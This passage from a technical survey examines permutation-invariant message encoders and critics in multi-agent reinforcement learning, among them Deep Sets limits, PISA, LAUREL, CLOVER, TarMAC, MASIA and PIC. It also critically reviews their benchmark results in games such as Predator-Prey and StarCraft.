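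Even a very large sum has a weakness if the encoder uses ReLU, the most common activation function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant. If two messages x and y lie in the same region, then

φ(x) + φ(y) = 2 × φ((x + y)/2)

Two scouts who report targets at positions 3 and 5 can therefore give the same total as two scouts who both report position 4. If a boundary between regions falls between 3 and 5, the totals may differ, but some closer pair of positions will still give the same total as their midpoint reported twice. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) contains this proof and shows that piecewise-linear encoders can succeed when the number of possible messages is finite. *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling* (Reshef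 and Dym, 2025) extends the negative result to networks that add up codes for pairs or larger groups of messages, as long as the groups are smaller than the whole collection.

Smooth activation functions avoid the exact collisions, but Reshef and Dym cite experiments in which smooth encoders separated different multisets so weakly that ReLU encoders often did better. They also prove that a sum of piecewise-linear codes can be injective if the messages in a collection always differ by some minimum distance. The smaller that distance, the larger the encoder has to be. Agents may often fail to meet this condition, since two robots side by side see almost the same thing. The damage is probably limited, because the multisets that collide are also nearly the same and usually require the same action.

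### PISA: rebuilding the messages from the sum

PISA (Permutation-Invariant Set Autoencoder) offers a direct measurement of what a fixed-size summary keeps. Kortvelesy, Morad and Prorok (2023), in *Permutation-Invariant Set Autoencoders with Fixed-Size Embeddings for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained one network to compress a collection of vectors into a single vector and a second network to rebuild the collection from it. The compression has four steps:

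1. A fixed rule based on the contents of the vectors gives each one a different number from 1 to n, its key.
2. One network turns each key into a vector as long as the summary, and another does the same for each element.
3. PISA multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products over all elements.
4. It adds a code for n, the number of elements.

To rebuild the collection, the second network estimates n from the summary. It then generates a vector for each key from 1 to n, multiplies the summary by that vector, and decodes the result into one element. The keys match each output to an input during training, so the network doesn't have to search for the best match between the two lists, as earlier methods did.

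The test data were random collections of up to 16 elements with six numbers each, so the largest contained 96 numbers. The correlation between the original and rebuilt elements was 0.9999 with a summary of 96 numbers and 0.9180 with 48. The best alternative was a GRU, a recurrent network that reads the elements one after another, which reached 0.9412 and 0.8228 respectively.

Random numbers are the hardest case because they contain no regularities that a network could exploit. A summary half the maximum size still has room for every collection of up to eight elements, the average size in this test, so the drop to 0.918 mostly reflects the larger collections. Real data compress better. In another experiment, Kortvelesy and colleagues turned each of up to 16 images of handwritten digits into 64 numbers, for a total of up to 1,024. A summary of 512 numbers gave nearly perfect pictures. With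 256, some digits were reconstructed as different ones, such as a 4 as a 0.

In a control experiment, replacing PISA's encoder with a plain Deep Sets encoder made the results significantly worse. PISA's encoder also adds up codes, but an element's key, and therefore its code, depends on the other elements in the collection. This makes PISA closer to sorting than to the theorem's φ.

In the other control, the keys followed the order in which the elements arrived. That version is not permutation invariant, yet it rebuilt the collections equally well. PISA's accuracy therefore did not come from invariance, though invariance still matters for a network that takes the summary as input.

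Kortvelesy and colleagues also used PISA to let simulated agents share what they see. Each agent observes some of the objects in a scene, compresses them into one message and sends it to its neighbours. The neighbours decode the messages they receive, remove duplicates, and compress the result again for the next round. To find duplicates, a separate classifier judges whether two reconstructed objects are the same, so a fire reported by two robots is counted once. After several rounds, each agent could reconstruct objects far outside its own view with a correlation of 0.9999, although the objects' features drifted slightly with every round of compression. The agents made no decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether better summaries lead to better actions.

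### Messages over a contended radio channel

In most simulated teams, every message arrives. Hu and colleagues built LAUREL, a system for a more realistic channel where the receiver can't predict which messages will arrive or when.

All agents share one radio channel. An agent with a message to send waits a random number of time slots and then listens. If the channel is free, the agent transmits with probability 0.3, and otherwise it draws a new waiting time. A receiver can decode a message only if the signal is sufficiently stronger than the background noise and any other transmissions. Obstacles weaken the signal. In a team of n agents, each one may receive from zero to n − 1 messages, in any order.

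The agents also learn when to send. At each step, an agent's network chooses a move and decides whether to transmit, based partly on the measured strength of the signals it receives. Teammates read a message one step after it was generated. This delay keeps the radio channel out of the network's computation within a step. The channel's successes and failures are not differentiable, so leaving it out lets training adjust the rest of the network in the usual way.

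For the messages that do arrive, LAUREL uses the Deep Sets recipe:

Φ(received messages) = sum of MLP(m) over all received messages m

The MLP has two layers and 128 hidden units, and it processes every message with the same weights. If no message arrives, the sum is zero. The agent can add a late message to the running total. It then combines the sum with its own observation.

Hu and colleagues prove that for some choice of weights this encoder is both permutation invariant and injective. The invariance comes from the addition. They prove injectivity using the result about multisets of bounded size from *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which requires a countable set of possible messages. They argue that every real system meets this condition, because a radio sends numbers with a fixed number of bits.

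The argument is correct, but it shows only that suitable weights exist for a large enough network. The network in the experiments may be too small or may never learn them. Hu and Krishnamachari, who use the same encoder in the 2026 system CLOVER, give an explicit construction with one hidden unit for each possible message. Even a message of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible values, but the encoder has only 128 hidden units. Codes that need fewer hidden units exist, but the proof does not show that training will find one.

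They also derive a bound for networks that only approximate the ideal code. If the network's error on any single message is at most ε and the team has N agents, two multisets with the same encoding can differ in their counts by at most 2(N − 1)ε. Counts are whole numbers, so with five agents an error below 1/8 would rule out every collision. But the ideal code has one output slot for each possible message, far more than a practical summary has.

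### Results in Predator-Prey and Lumberjacks

In Predator-Prey, several predators search a grid for a stationary prey, and the game ends when all of them have reached it. Hu and colleagues used three predators on a 10 × 10 grid with one wall, and each predator saw only its own square. With LAUREL, the predators took an average of 20.5 steps to finish. With IC3Net, an earlier system in which agents also decide when to communicate but average the messages they receive, they took 25.6. When the background noise and the wall's effect on the signal varied between games, they took 21.1 steps with LAUREL and 32.8 with IC3Net.

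CLOVER adds a new mixer, the network that merges the agents' value estimates during training. The mixer's output also depends on which messages got through. For example, it can give the first agent's estimate more weight if that agent's message reached the second agent.

With four predators on the 10 × 10 grid, CLOVER finished in 19.7 steps, while QMIX, whose agents don't communicate, took 25.0. Adding attention-weighted messages to QMIX raised its time to 43.0 steps. Hu and Krishnamachari suggest that unreliable delivery makes learning harder for such systems. On a 7 × 7 grid with three predators, all the communicating methods ended at about 13 steps, and CLOVER's only advantage was reaching this level sooner than the attention version of QMIX.

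In Lumberjacks, a tree falls only when at least two agents stand next to it. The team gains 0.5 for each felled tree and 0.05 for seeing one, and loses 0.1 per step. With five agents and three trees on a 10 × 10 grid, CLOVER's average score was −8.45, compared with −9.45 without communication. Communication helps less when agents often meet by chance. When Hu and colleagues used five agents and only two trees, QMIX, which has no communication, did about as well as LAUREL because two agents often ended up at the same tree.

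The agents also learned to save bandwidth. CLOVER's predators transmitted in about 65% of steps and did about as well as agents that always transmitted. They transmitted most often at the start of a game and when one of them found the prey.

### What the comparisons test

LAUREL and CLOVER differ from their rivals in several ways, so these results don't isolate the encoder's effect. Hu and colleagues tested the encoder separately in Predator-Prey, and Hu and Krishnamachari repeat those figures and add results for Lumberjacks. All versions used the same radio channel and an ordinary mixer. Lower figures are better in both games. They count steps in Predator-Prey and probably in Lumberjacks too, though the paper gives no unit for the latter.

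| Encoder | Predator-Prey | Lumberjacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slot for each sender, then a network | 24.03 ± 5.12 | 29.00 ± 3.60 |
| Average of the messages, then a network | 21.24 ± 0.98 | 38.15 ± 1.27 |
| A network for each message, then a sum | 18.71 ± 0.58 | 22.58 ± 1.25 |

The sum encoder performed best in both games. However, the fixed-slot encoder also ignores arrival order, because it always puts agent 2's message in agent 2's slot and fills the slot with zeros if the message is lost. The comparison therefore does not measure how much random arrival order would harm a network that concatenates messages as they come in, and neither paper tests such a network. It does show a benefit from using the same weights for every sender's message. Even that benefit is uncertain in Predator-Prey, where the fixed-slot results varied so much across the five training runs that the difference was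 significant only at the 10% level.

LAUREL and the averaging encoder differ in two ways. LAUREL applies its network to each message and then adds the results, while the averaging encoder averages the messages and then applies its network. An encoder that processed each message separately and then averaged the results would show whether the count of messages matters or only the separate processing. The averaging encoder did worst of all in Lumberjacks, where agents have to pair up at particular trees, possibly because the average of two positions may be a place where no agent is standing.

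Hu and Krishnamachari also replaced CLOVER's mixer with the standard QMIX mixer and kept everything else the same. The result went from 19.7 to 21.4 steps in the four-predator game and from a score of −8.6 to −10.1 in Lumberjacks. They attribute the difference mainly to CLOVER's mixer using the communication graph, but the two mixers also differ in that only CLOVER's is guaranteed to be invariant to relabelling.

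In Predator-Prey, the mixer explains the smaller part of CLOVER's gain. QMIX agents that did not communicate needed 25.0 steps, and agents with CLOVER's communication but QMIX's mixer needed 21.4, so 3.6 of the 5.3 steps that CLOVER saved came without the new mixer. Those 3.6 steps are the joint effect of sending messages, learning when to send them, measuring the signal and encoding the received messages.

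## TarMAC and MASIA: agents that weigh messages by attention

The sum encoders described so far process each message the same way for every receiver, but a message that one agent needs can be useless to another. In a rescue team, a report of smoke in the kitchen matters to a firefighting robot but hardly at all to a bomb-disposal robot. Attention instead takes a weighted average of the messages, with weights that depend on both the message and the receiver. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) used attention in *TarMAC* to let agents learn whom their messages are for.

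### How a TarMAC agent reads its messages

A TarMAC message has two parts. The value v holds the content, a vector of 32 numbers. The signature k, which other work on attention calls a key, has 16 numbers and describes the kind of agent that the message should reach. Receiver j combines the messages in four steps:

1. It computes a query qⱼ from its own hidden state. The query also has 16 numbers and describes the information the agent needs.
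2. It gives message i the score sᵢ = (qⱼ · kᵢ)/√16, where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sₖ) over all messages k). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It computes its input cⱼ = sum of αᵢvᵢ over all messages.

In one of the test games, four agents search a picture for coloured shapes, and agent 4 has to find blue. When agent 2 passes over a blue shape, agent 4 starts to give agent 2's messages a high weight and later reaches the blue shape. Das and colleagues think that agent 2's signature encodes the colour it sees and its value encodes its coordinates.

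The agents learn all this from the team's reward alone, because every step is differentiable. Each agent also weighs its own message, which helps when it has already reached its goal and only needs to stay there. Before acting, the agents can exchange a second round of messages, in which each updates its hidden state with cⱼ and then computes a new signature, value and query.

### Why the listing order drops out

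Suppose the same messages reach the receiver in a different order. Step 1 doesn't involve the messages. Step 2 scores each message separately, so each score stays the same. The denominator in step 3 is a sum over all messages, which is the same in any order, so each weight stays the same too. Step 4 adds up the same products in a different order, so the result is permutation invariant.

For example, let two messages have scores of 2 and 0 and values of 10 and 0. Since e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12, and the output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 0 = 8.8. If the messages arrive in the other order, the output is 0.12 × 0 + 0.88 × 10, which is also 8.8.

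Attention is a special case of the Deep Sets form. The encoder turns each message into the pair (eˢ × v, eˢ), where v is the message's value and s is its score against the receiver's query. The pairs are added together, and the outer function divides the first sum by the second. For example, two messages with scores 2 and 0 and values 10 and 0 give the sums (73.9, 8.39), so the output is about 8.8.

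### Attention cannot count senders

If two more teammates send exact copies of these messages, the totals double to (147.8, 16.8), but their ratio is still 8.8, so the output does not reflect the number of messages. *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (2019) proves in general that if one multiset contains the same items as another in the same proportions but is k times as large, attention maps both to the same output. When all the scores are equal, attention is the mean, which has the same weakness.

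TarMAC partly avoids the problem because the average always includes the receiver's own message exactly once. Suppose that message has score 0 and value 0, and each teammate who reports a fire sends score 2 and value 10. One report gives 8.8, two give 9.4 and three give 9.6, so the receiver can in principle tell them apart. But the differences shrink quickly, and the ambiguity returns if a teammate sends the same message as the receiver's own. Two reports and one such teammate also give 8.8, the same as one report.

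A more reliable remedy is to include the number of messages in the formula. *GNN-VPA* (2024) divides a sum of n items by √n instead of n. If the items 0 and 1 have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sets {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1} have the same mean, but dividing by √n gives (0.71, 0.71) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. For attention, the equivalent is to multiply the output by √n, which turns an output of 8.8 into 12.5 for two messages and 17.6 for four.

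### What attention added in TarMAC's tests

In some tests, Das and colleagues used a version of TarMAC that averages the messages, which isolates the effect of the weights. In the game with coloured shapes, each agent sees a 5 × 5 patch and its own coordinates, and the reward is the fraction of agents standing on their goals. In a second game, four agents must find the fireplace in a simulated house using only first-person camera images. The table gives success rates in percent.

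| Task | No communication | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 picture, all find red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 50 × 50 picture, all find red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| 50 × 50 picture, goals red, red, green, blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| House, all find the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

When all the agents searched for red, the same messages were relevant to everyone and attention added nothing. When the goals differed, attention gained 3.4 points over averaging, but the standard errors of the two results were 2.1 and 2.5 points, so this is weak evidence. In the house, attention gained 4.6 points even though all four agents had the same goal. Agents with attention also reached the fireplace in fewer steps, a mean of 82.5 compared with 101.3 for agents that averaged the messages.

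On the hard version of the traffic game, CommNet succeeded in 78.9% of games. TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% with one round of messages and 97.1% with two, so most of its lead over CommNet came from the second round. Das and colleagues don't test how much CommNet would gain from a second round. Shrinking the value in each TarMAC message to a single number hardly lowered the success rate.

The clearest result comes from IC3Net, where Das and colleagues replaced averaging with attention and left the rest of the system unchanged. In Predator-Prey, three predators needed 8.3 steps with attention and 8.9 without, and five needed 12.7 and 13.0. The gap was much larger for ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid, which needed 41.7 steps with attention and 52.4 without. These are averages over only three training runs, but they fit the idea that choosing among messages helps more when there are more of them.

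Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every receiver gets at least a trace of every message. Das and colleagues point out that this makes plain TarMAC unsuitable for games with opponents, since agents would leak information to them, so they combined it with IC3Net, which lets an agent stay silent.

### MASIA: one shared summary, fitted to each agent

A TarMAC agent has to learn what to send and how to read what it receives from the reward alone, which may be a weak signal in a complicated game. *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds two more training signals. In its system, MASIA, every agent broadcasts its raw observation and runs the same encoder over all the observations.

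The encoder first applies self-attention. It computes a query, a key and a value from each observation, then uses each agent's query to weigh the values of the whole team. This gives a matrix H with one row per agent, which an integration network turns into a single summary z.

Two extra losses train the encoder alongside the usual reinforcement learning:

- A decoder tries to rebuild the true state of the game from z, and the loss is the squared error. This pushes the encoder to keep everything the team knows.
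- A transition model takes z and the team's actions and predicts the next z, then uses its own prediction to predict the one after that. The loss compares both predictions with the summaries that the encoder later computes from the real observations.

The true state is available only in the simulator, so both helper networks are used only during training. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) adds a similar signal to its attention mechanism by having a network predict the agents' next observations from their previous observations and the messages they received.

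Since z is the same for all agents, MASIA adapts it to each one with a focusing network, which takes the agent's own observation and produces a weight between 0 and 1 for every entry of z. The agent multiplies each entry by its weight and combines the result with its own observation to choose an action. In a traffic game, two cars that were in similar situations and far from the junction had nearly identical focusing weights.

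### Is MASIA's encoder permutation invariant?

Self-attention alone is permutation equivariant rather than invariant. Row i of H is the output for agent i's query, so reordering the observations reorders the rows in the same way. Guan and colleagues describe the encoder as permutation invariant because it uses self-attention, but whether the whole encoder is invariant depends on how the integration network reduces the rows to one vector.

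The extended paper, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tried three ways to combine the rows: taking their mean, taking their sum, and passing each row through the same recurrent network before joining the outputs end to end. The mean and sum are invariant, but in the third method each agent contributes a block of eight numbers, so reordering the agents reorders the blocks. The third method performed best, and all the published results use it.

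The encoder behind MASIA's results is therefore equivariant in its blocks, not invariant. This matters because the next network treats the blocks differently depending on their position. Suppose each block is a single number, z = (2, 5, 1), and an agent's focusing weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The agent gets (1.8, 0.5, 0.1), which mostly reflects the first teammate. If the first two teammates swap places, z becomes (5, 2, 1). The focusing weights depend only on the agent's own observation, so they don't change, and the agent gets (4.5, 0.2, 0.1), which mostly reflects the teammate who was originally second.

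MASIA can put each sender's block in a fixed slot, so the order in which messages arrive doesn't affect the output. But a block's position then works as a sender ID, and relabelling the agents can change their actions. The summary also grows with the team, from 48 numbers for six agents to 80 for ten, so the networks that take it as input work for only one team size.

Guan and colleagues give no figures for the two invariant versions and don't explain why the third did better. One possible reason is that joined blocks hold more information than a pooled vector the width of one block. Another is that the decoder has to reconstruct the true state. If that state lists the agents in index order, the reconstruction loss works against invariance, because an invariant summary doesn't show which agent belongs in which place.

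### MASIA's results

The 2022 MASIA experiments cover two versions of each of four games, with five training runs per method. In Hallway, three agents start at random points in corridors of length 4, 6 and 10. Each sees only its own position, and they succeed only if they all reach the goal at the same time. QMIX, whose agents don't communicate, failed. TarMAC did poorly, while MASIA and a version in which agents receive all the raw observations succeeded. In two StarCraft battles where a single scout sees the enemy, MASIA learned quickly and matched or beat the others. In a foraging game, it performed about as well as TarMAC and QMIX.

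The extra losses seem to account for part of this. Without either of them, some training runs failed to solve a harder Hallway game with two groups of agents within two million steps.

The 2023 paper adds offline learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games without playing new ones. Guan and colleagues combined each communication method with the same offline algorithm and tested it on eight scenarios, with five sets of recordings per scenario. MASIA had or tied for the highest average score in 30 of the 40 cases.

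MASIA's biggest lead was in the two-group Hallway game. With recordings of poor play, MASIA succeeded in 73.4% of games, TarMAC in 53.4%, and agents that received all the raw observations in 40.8%. Agents without communication never succeeded. With recordings of medium quality, MASIA succeeded in 81.9% of games, TarMAC in 35.6%, and agents with all the raw observations in 38.6%.

MASIA did less well on traffic, where it led in only four of ten cases. On the easy junction with medium-quality recordings, it scored 87.3, while agents that didn't communicate scored 96.8.

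These comparisons show that MASIA as a whole often works better than TarMAC. They can't show what invariance contributes, since only TarMAC is fully invariant.

### When a plain average does as well

In the counting game of Vanneste and colleagues, where agents report how many others share their label, attention never did better than averaging, even though it includes averaging as a special case. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the maximum.

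| Agents | Possible labels | No communication | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

The mean's lead over attention widened as the number of labels grew, although Vanneste and colleagues had expected attention to overtake it once there were more labels than the 16 numbers in a message. The lead did not keep widening as the team grew, because both methods got much worse. With eight agents, the results varied so much between runs that the lead could be chance.

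Selective attention also makes this task harder. With seven teammates and equal weights, matching messages receive 0.14 of the total weight if there is one match and 0.29 if there are two, which are easy to tell apart. If matching messages score 5 points higher than the rest, the shares are 0.96 and 0.98, so an agent that focuses on the relevant messages loses the count it needs. Attention can avoid this by scoring all messages equally, but the agent has to learn to do so in training.

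Results from StarCraft battles are more mixed. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, compared attention with the mean in teams whose agents can talk only to neighbours and relay information over several hops. On the hardest map, where six agents face eight opponents, teams using attention won more often than teams using the mean at every number of hops tested. On two maps with ten agents, the mean did about as well as attention when information travelled five or ten hops, but attention did better with a single hop.

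Together with the TarMAC results, this suggests that attention helps most when agents have few chances to communicate and only some of the messages matter to each receiver. Averaging the messages takes less computation and can work just as well when agents communicate repeatedly or need every message equally.

### Recent protocols

In the system of Shaik and colleagues, the order of incoming messages doesn't affect a receiver's summary, but each agent has its own attention weights and policy. After each update, agents average their attention weights with those of their neighbours, so the weights become similar but not equal. Relabelling the agents can therefore change what the team does.

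Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, scale attention to teams of 100 agents. Each agent decides whether to send a message and picks one recipient, whose mailbox holds incoming messages for the next step. The recipient combines them with an attention rule that has no trainable weights, using its own message vector as the query and each incoming message as both key and value. Vora and colleagues treat the mailbox as a multiset, and the resulting summary is permutation invariant.

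This form makes it easy to measure what one message contributed. SCoUT removes a sender by dropping its term and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example with scores 2 and 0, removing the first message changes the output from 8.8 to 0. During training, a critic estimates how well the recipient will do with and without the message, and the sender learns from the difference whether sending it was worthwhile.

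In a pursuit game with 40 pursuers and 16 evaders, SCoUT caught 93% of the evaders, but only 18% without this signal. In battles between equal teams of 20 to 100 agents, SCoUT won every test game. Vora and colleagues didn't try other ways of combining the messages, so the results don't show how much the attention rule matters.

SCoUT processes messages without regard to order but doesn't treat senders and recipients symmetrically. The part of the network that picks a recipient has one output for each agent's index number, so it can learn to prefer agent 7 because of its number.

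Some recent designs give up invariance in the reading step as well. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attention to select which messages are worth sending, but the receiver then processes them one at a time, updating a hidden state with each. This handles any number of messages, but the final state generally depends on their order unless training happens to remove that dependence.

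## PIC: what a fixed agent order costs in training

The experiments with TarMAC and MASIA compared systems that differed in several ways, so they don't show whether invariance itself helps agents learn. A more direct test uses the critic, a network that estimates during training how good the agents' joint situation and actions are. The critic takes in one vector per agent, just as a receiver takes in one message per sender. If the agents are interchangeable, the order in which they are listed shouldn't affect its output. The agents in the PIC experiments send no messages, and they don't need the critic after training.

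### One situation, several values

MADDPG, a common method for training teams of agents, gives its critic all the agents' observations and actions, concatenated in a fixed order. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise the critic's estimate. Suppose two identical robots search a building, one in the kitchen and the other on the stairs. The critic receives (kitchen, stairs) if robot 1 is in the kitchen, and (stairs, kitchen) if the robots have traded places. Both situations are equally good, but the critic applies different weights to the two slots, so it may value one at 8 and the other at 5. Only further training on both can make the values match. Until then, the policy updates for a robot in the kitchen depend on whether it is robot 1 or robot 2.

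Liu, Yeh and Schwing note in *PIC* that with four agents, a single situation can get 4! = 24 different values, one for each order in which the agents are listed. In *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023) count the duplicates in a small example where each agent is in one of 30 states. Two agents have 900 possible listings but only 465 distinct situations. Five agents have 24.3 million listings but only 278,256 distinct situations, about 1% as many.

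The duplicate inputs require extra training only if agents actually trade places. If robot 1 starts every game in the kitchen and stays there, the critic never receives the input with the robots swapped.

### PIC's graph layers and final maximum

PIC stands for permutation invariant critic. It starts with one row of numbers per agent, containing that agent's observation and action, and passes the rows through two graph layers. With N agents, each layer computes

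new row = ReLU(own row × W_self + (sum of the other rows)/N × W_other)

All agents share the two weight matrices. The layer is the same as CommNet's except for a slightly different divisor, so it is equivariant. PIC then takes the maximum over the agents in each column, and a last layer turns the resulting vector into one value.

If both weights are 3, the layer turns (2, 5, 1) into (12, 18, 10) and (5, 1, 2) into (18, 10, 12), as in the CommNet example. The maximum is 18 for both orders.

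Shared weights also keep the critic small. With eight agents, PIC has about 40,000 weights and an ordinary critic has 44,000. With 100 agents, PIC has 46,000 and the ordinary critic has 413,000.

Some teams have different types of agents, such as small fast robots and big slow ones. PIC therefore adds two trainable numbers to each agent's row, and all agents of the same type share the same two numbers. These numbers move with the agent when the list changes order, so the critic stays invariant. But if a fast robot and a slow one trade places in the building, the critic's value can now change, as it should.

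### Results with 3 to 200 agents

Liu and colleagues tested PIC on four tasks in a simulator where agents move as particles on a plane. In navigation, agents spread out to cover landmarks. In pursuit, slow predators chase faster prey, and in pushing, agents move a large ball to a target. The fourth task is navigation with two types of agent and a penalty when a small agent hits a big one. They compared PIC with MADDPG using an ordinary critic, and with a second baseline that shuffled the order of the agents in the critic's input during training. Each method trained for 60,000 episodes, in five runs. The table gives average rewards at the end of training for half of the 20 settings, where higher is better.

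| Task | Agents | Ordinary critic | Shuffled inputs | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| Navigation | 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| Navigation | 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| Navigation | 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |
| Pursuit | 3 | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Pursuit | 30 | −377 | −94 | 6,662 |
| Pushing | 6 | −562 | −673 | −402 |
| Pushing | 30 | −3,500 | −3,762 | −3,117 |
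| Two types | 16 | −3,410 | −3,479 | −1,826 |
| Two types | 100 | −121,563 | −130,028 | −94,324 |

Liu and colleagues put the gain at 15% to 50%, but their results ranged more widely. In navigation, PIC cut the penalty by 2% with three agents, 69% with 15 and 13% with 200. The difference with three agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and with 200 agents it was barely significant. In one setting, with eight agents of two types, the paper lists scores for PIC and the ordinary critic that are identical to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error.

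In small teams, the two critics are about the same size, so size can't explain the gains. In a team of 100, the ordinary critic has nine times as many weights, so the comparison mixes the effect of order with the effect of size.

An invariant critic can also do worse than an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues tested a version of PIC that is still invariant but connects each agent only to its nearest neighbours. In pursuit with 15 predators, the best policy trained with six neighbours per agent scored 3,163, compared with 4,416 for the ordinary critic's best policy and 10,239 for the best policy from PIC with all agents connected. In this task, information about the whole team mattered more than invariance.

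### Shuffled inputs don't close the gap

The simplest way to teach an ordinary critic that order is irrelevant is to shuffle its inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, shuffling raised the reward in 9 of the 20 settings, lowered it in 11, and never matched PIC. One likely reason is that 15 agents can be ordered in 1.3 trillion ways, while a training run had at most 3 million time steps.

*Experience Augmentation* (2020) reports faster learning with a method that also shuffles the agents in stored experience, but makes additional training updates on the shuffled copies. These extra updates may explain the better result, since they let the network learn more from each game.

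Hao and colleagues tried shuffling with extra updates in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. When they combined this method with QMIX, it helped on one of four maps, and learning collapsed on the other three. They also tried sorting the units by type and distance before they enter the network. Sorting helped a little on two maps and hurt on the other two.

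### From ten inputs to a hundred

The PIC experiments used a newly trained critic for each team size, so they don't show whether a network trained on a small group still works in a larger one. Zaheer and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, adding digits. They trained a Deep Sets network on 100,000 groups of at most ten digits, with only each group's total as the label, and then tested it on groups of up to 100. They compared it with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which read the same digits one at a time and had similar numbers of layers and weights. An answer counted as correct only if it rounded to the exact total. Deep Sets stayed accurate on much larger groups than the recurrent networks did.

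In a second version, the digits were handwritten images and the test groups had up to 50. The best classifiers misread about 1% of these images, so the chance of at least one mistake in a group of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The network's error rate was close to this, which suggests that nearly all its errors came from misreading the digits rather than adding them.

The task suits Deep Sets unusually well because the network adds up its encoder's outputs and the right answer is a sum. If the encoder turns each image into its digit, the network is correct for any group size. The evidence for generalizing to other group sizes is weaker for teams, whose best behaviour often changes with their size. Paulos and colleagues' defenders, who also added up encoded messages, gradually fell behind the expert in teams larger than those in training.

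Hao and colleagues report a more modest kind of transfer in StarCraft. They trained agents in teams of five, loaded the trained networks into teams of 12, and continued training. These agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch. The same held for two other pairs of maps.

### Invariance in each agent's own network

A critic returns a single number, but the network that controls a StarCraft unit has to score many actions. Some scores, such as the value of moving left, should be invariant, meaning they stay the same if the enemies appear in a different order. Others, such as the values of attacking particular enemies, should be equivariant. If the first two enemies swap places in the list, "attack enemy 1" should get the value that "attack enemy 2" had.

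If a network pools all the units into one summary and computes every score from that, its attack scores can't follow a change in the order of the enemies, because the summary no longer shows which enemy is first in the list. Hao and colleagues therefore replace the input and output layers of an existing network and leave the middle as it is. The new input layer is invariant, and the new output layer uses each enemy's features again to score an attack on that enemy.

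They built two versions:

- The Dynamic Permutation Network (DPN) stores one weight matrix for each unit in the observation. A small selection network looks at a unit's features and picks a matrix for it, wherever the unit stands in the list. DPN multiplies each unit's features by the chosen matrix and adds up the results.
- The Hyper Policy Network (HPN) has no fixed stock of matrices. A second network, known as a hypernetwork, generates a matrix from each unit's own features.

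Both output layers work the same way, with a matrix that depends on the enemy's features and not on its position.

Hao and colleagues added HPN to a carefully tuned QMIX and tested it on eight difficult maps. The median win rate over five runs reached 100% on almost all of them. On the map where five marines face six, HPN reached an 80% win rate in a quarter of the time steps that plain QMIX needed. HPN has about 73,000 weights on that map, compared with 30,000 for QMIX, but enlarging QMIX to 110,000 weights made it worse.

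HPN also worked as a critic. In PIC's navigation task with 6, 100 and 200 agents, it learned faster than PIC and ended with higher rewards.

### Why simple invariant networks lost to QMIX

Hao and colleagues also tried a plain Deep Sets input layer and a graph network like PIC's. Both were invariant, and both did worse than ordinary QMIX, which reads the units in a fixed order.

They blame the shared encoder, which uses the same weight matrix for every unit. In a small experiment that supports this, two agents each hold a whole number from 1 to 30, and the network has to predict the product. After training, the mean squared error was 1,401 for Deep Sets, 1,496 for an ordinary network with shuffled inputs, 120 for DPN, 49 for attention and 6 for HPN.

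The best possible guess from the sum of the two numbers alone has an error of about 1,492, so the Deep Sets network had learned little more than the sum. An encoder that outputs x and x² would have been enough, because the sums of those two outputs determine the product. Like the networks in the Deep Sets theorem, HPN applies one function to every unit and adds up the results, so its advantage comes from a richer encoder.

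The Deep Sets version also did worse partly because it lacked an equivariant output layer. When Hao and colleagues gave it HPN's output layer, it beat ordinary QMIX, though not the full HPN. The maps may also have helped QMIX, because their starting positions are fixed and the same enemy often appears in the same place and slot. Hao and colleagues tried three maps from a newer version of the benchmark, which randomises starting positions and unit types. HPN clearly improved VDN, a method that adds up the agents' value estimates, on all three.

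### Later designs

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *Addressing Permutation Challenges in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use attention to undo changes of order. Their first version rearranges each observation to match the order at the start of the game, so it still depends on that order. Their second version rearranges the network's weights to match the current input, and it performed better than the first. It also won more often than the other methods, including PIC and HPN, in 68% of the StarCraft evaluations.

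*SPECTra* (2025) points out two remaining weaknesses of HPN. Its sum can't give more weight to the units that matter most, and QMIX's mixer still depends on agent order. Hu and Krishnamachari treat agents in the mixer much as HPN treats units. One shared function generates each agent's mixing weights from that agent's own data, so the weights stay with the agent when the order changes. Graph layers and a final pooling step then give the same team value for any order.

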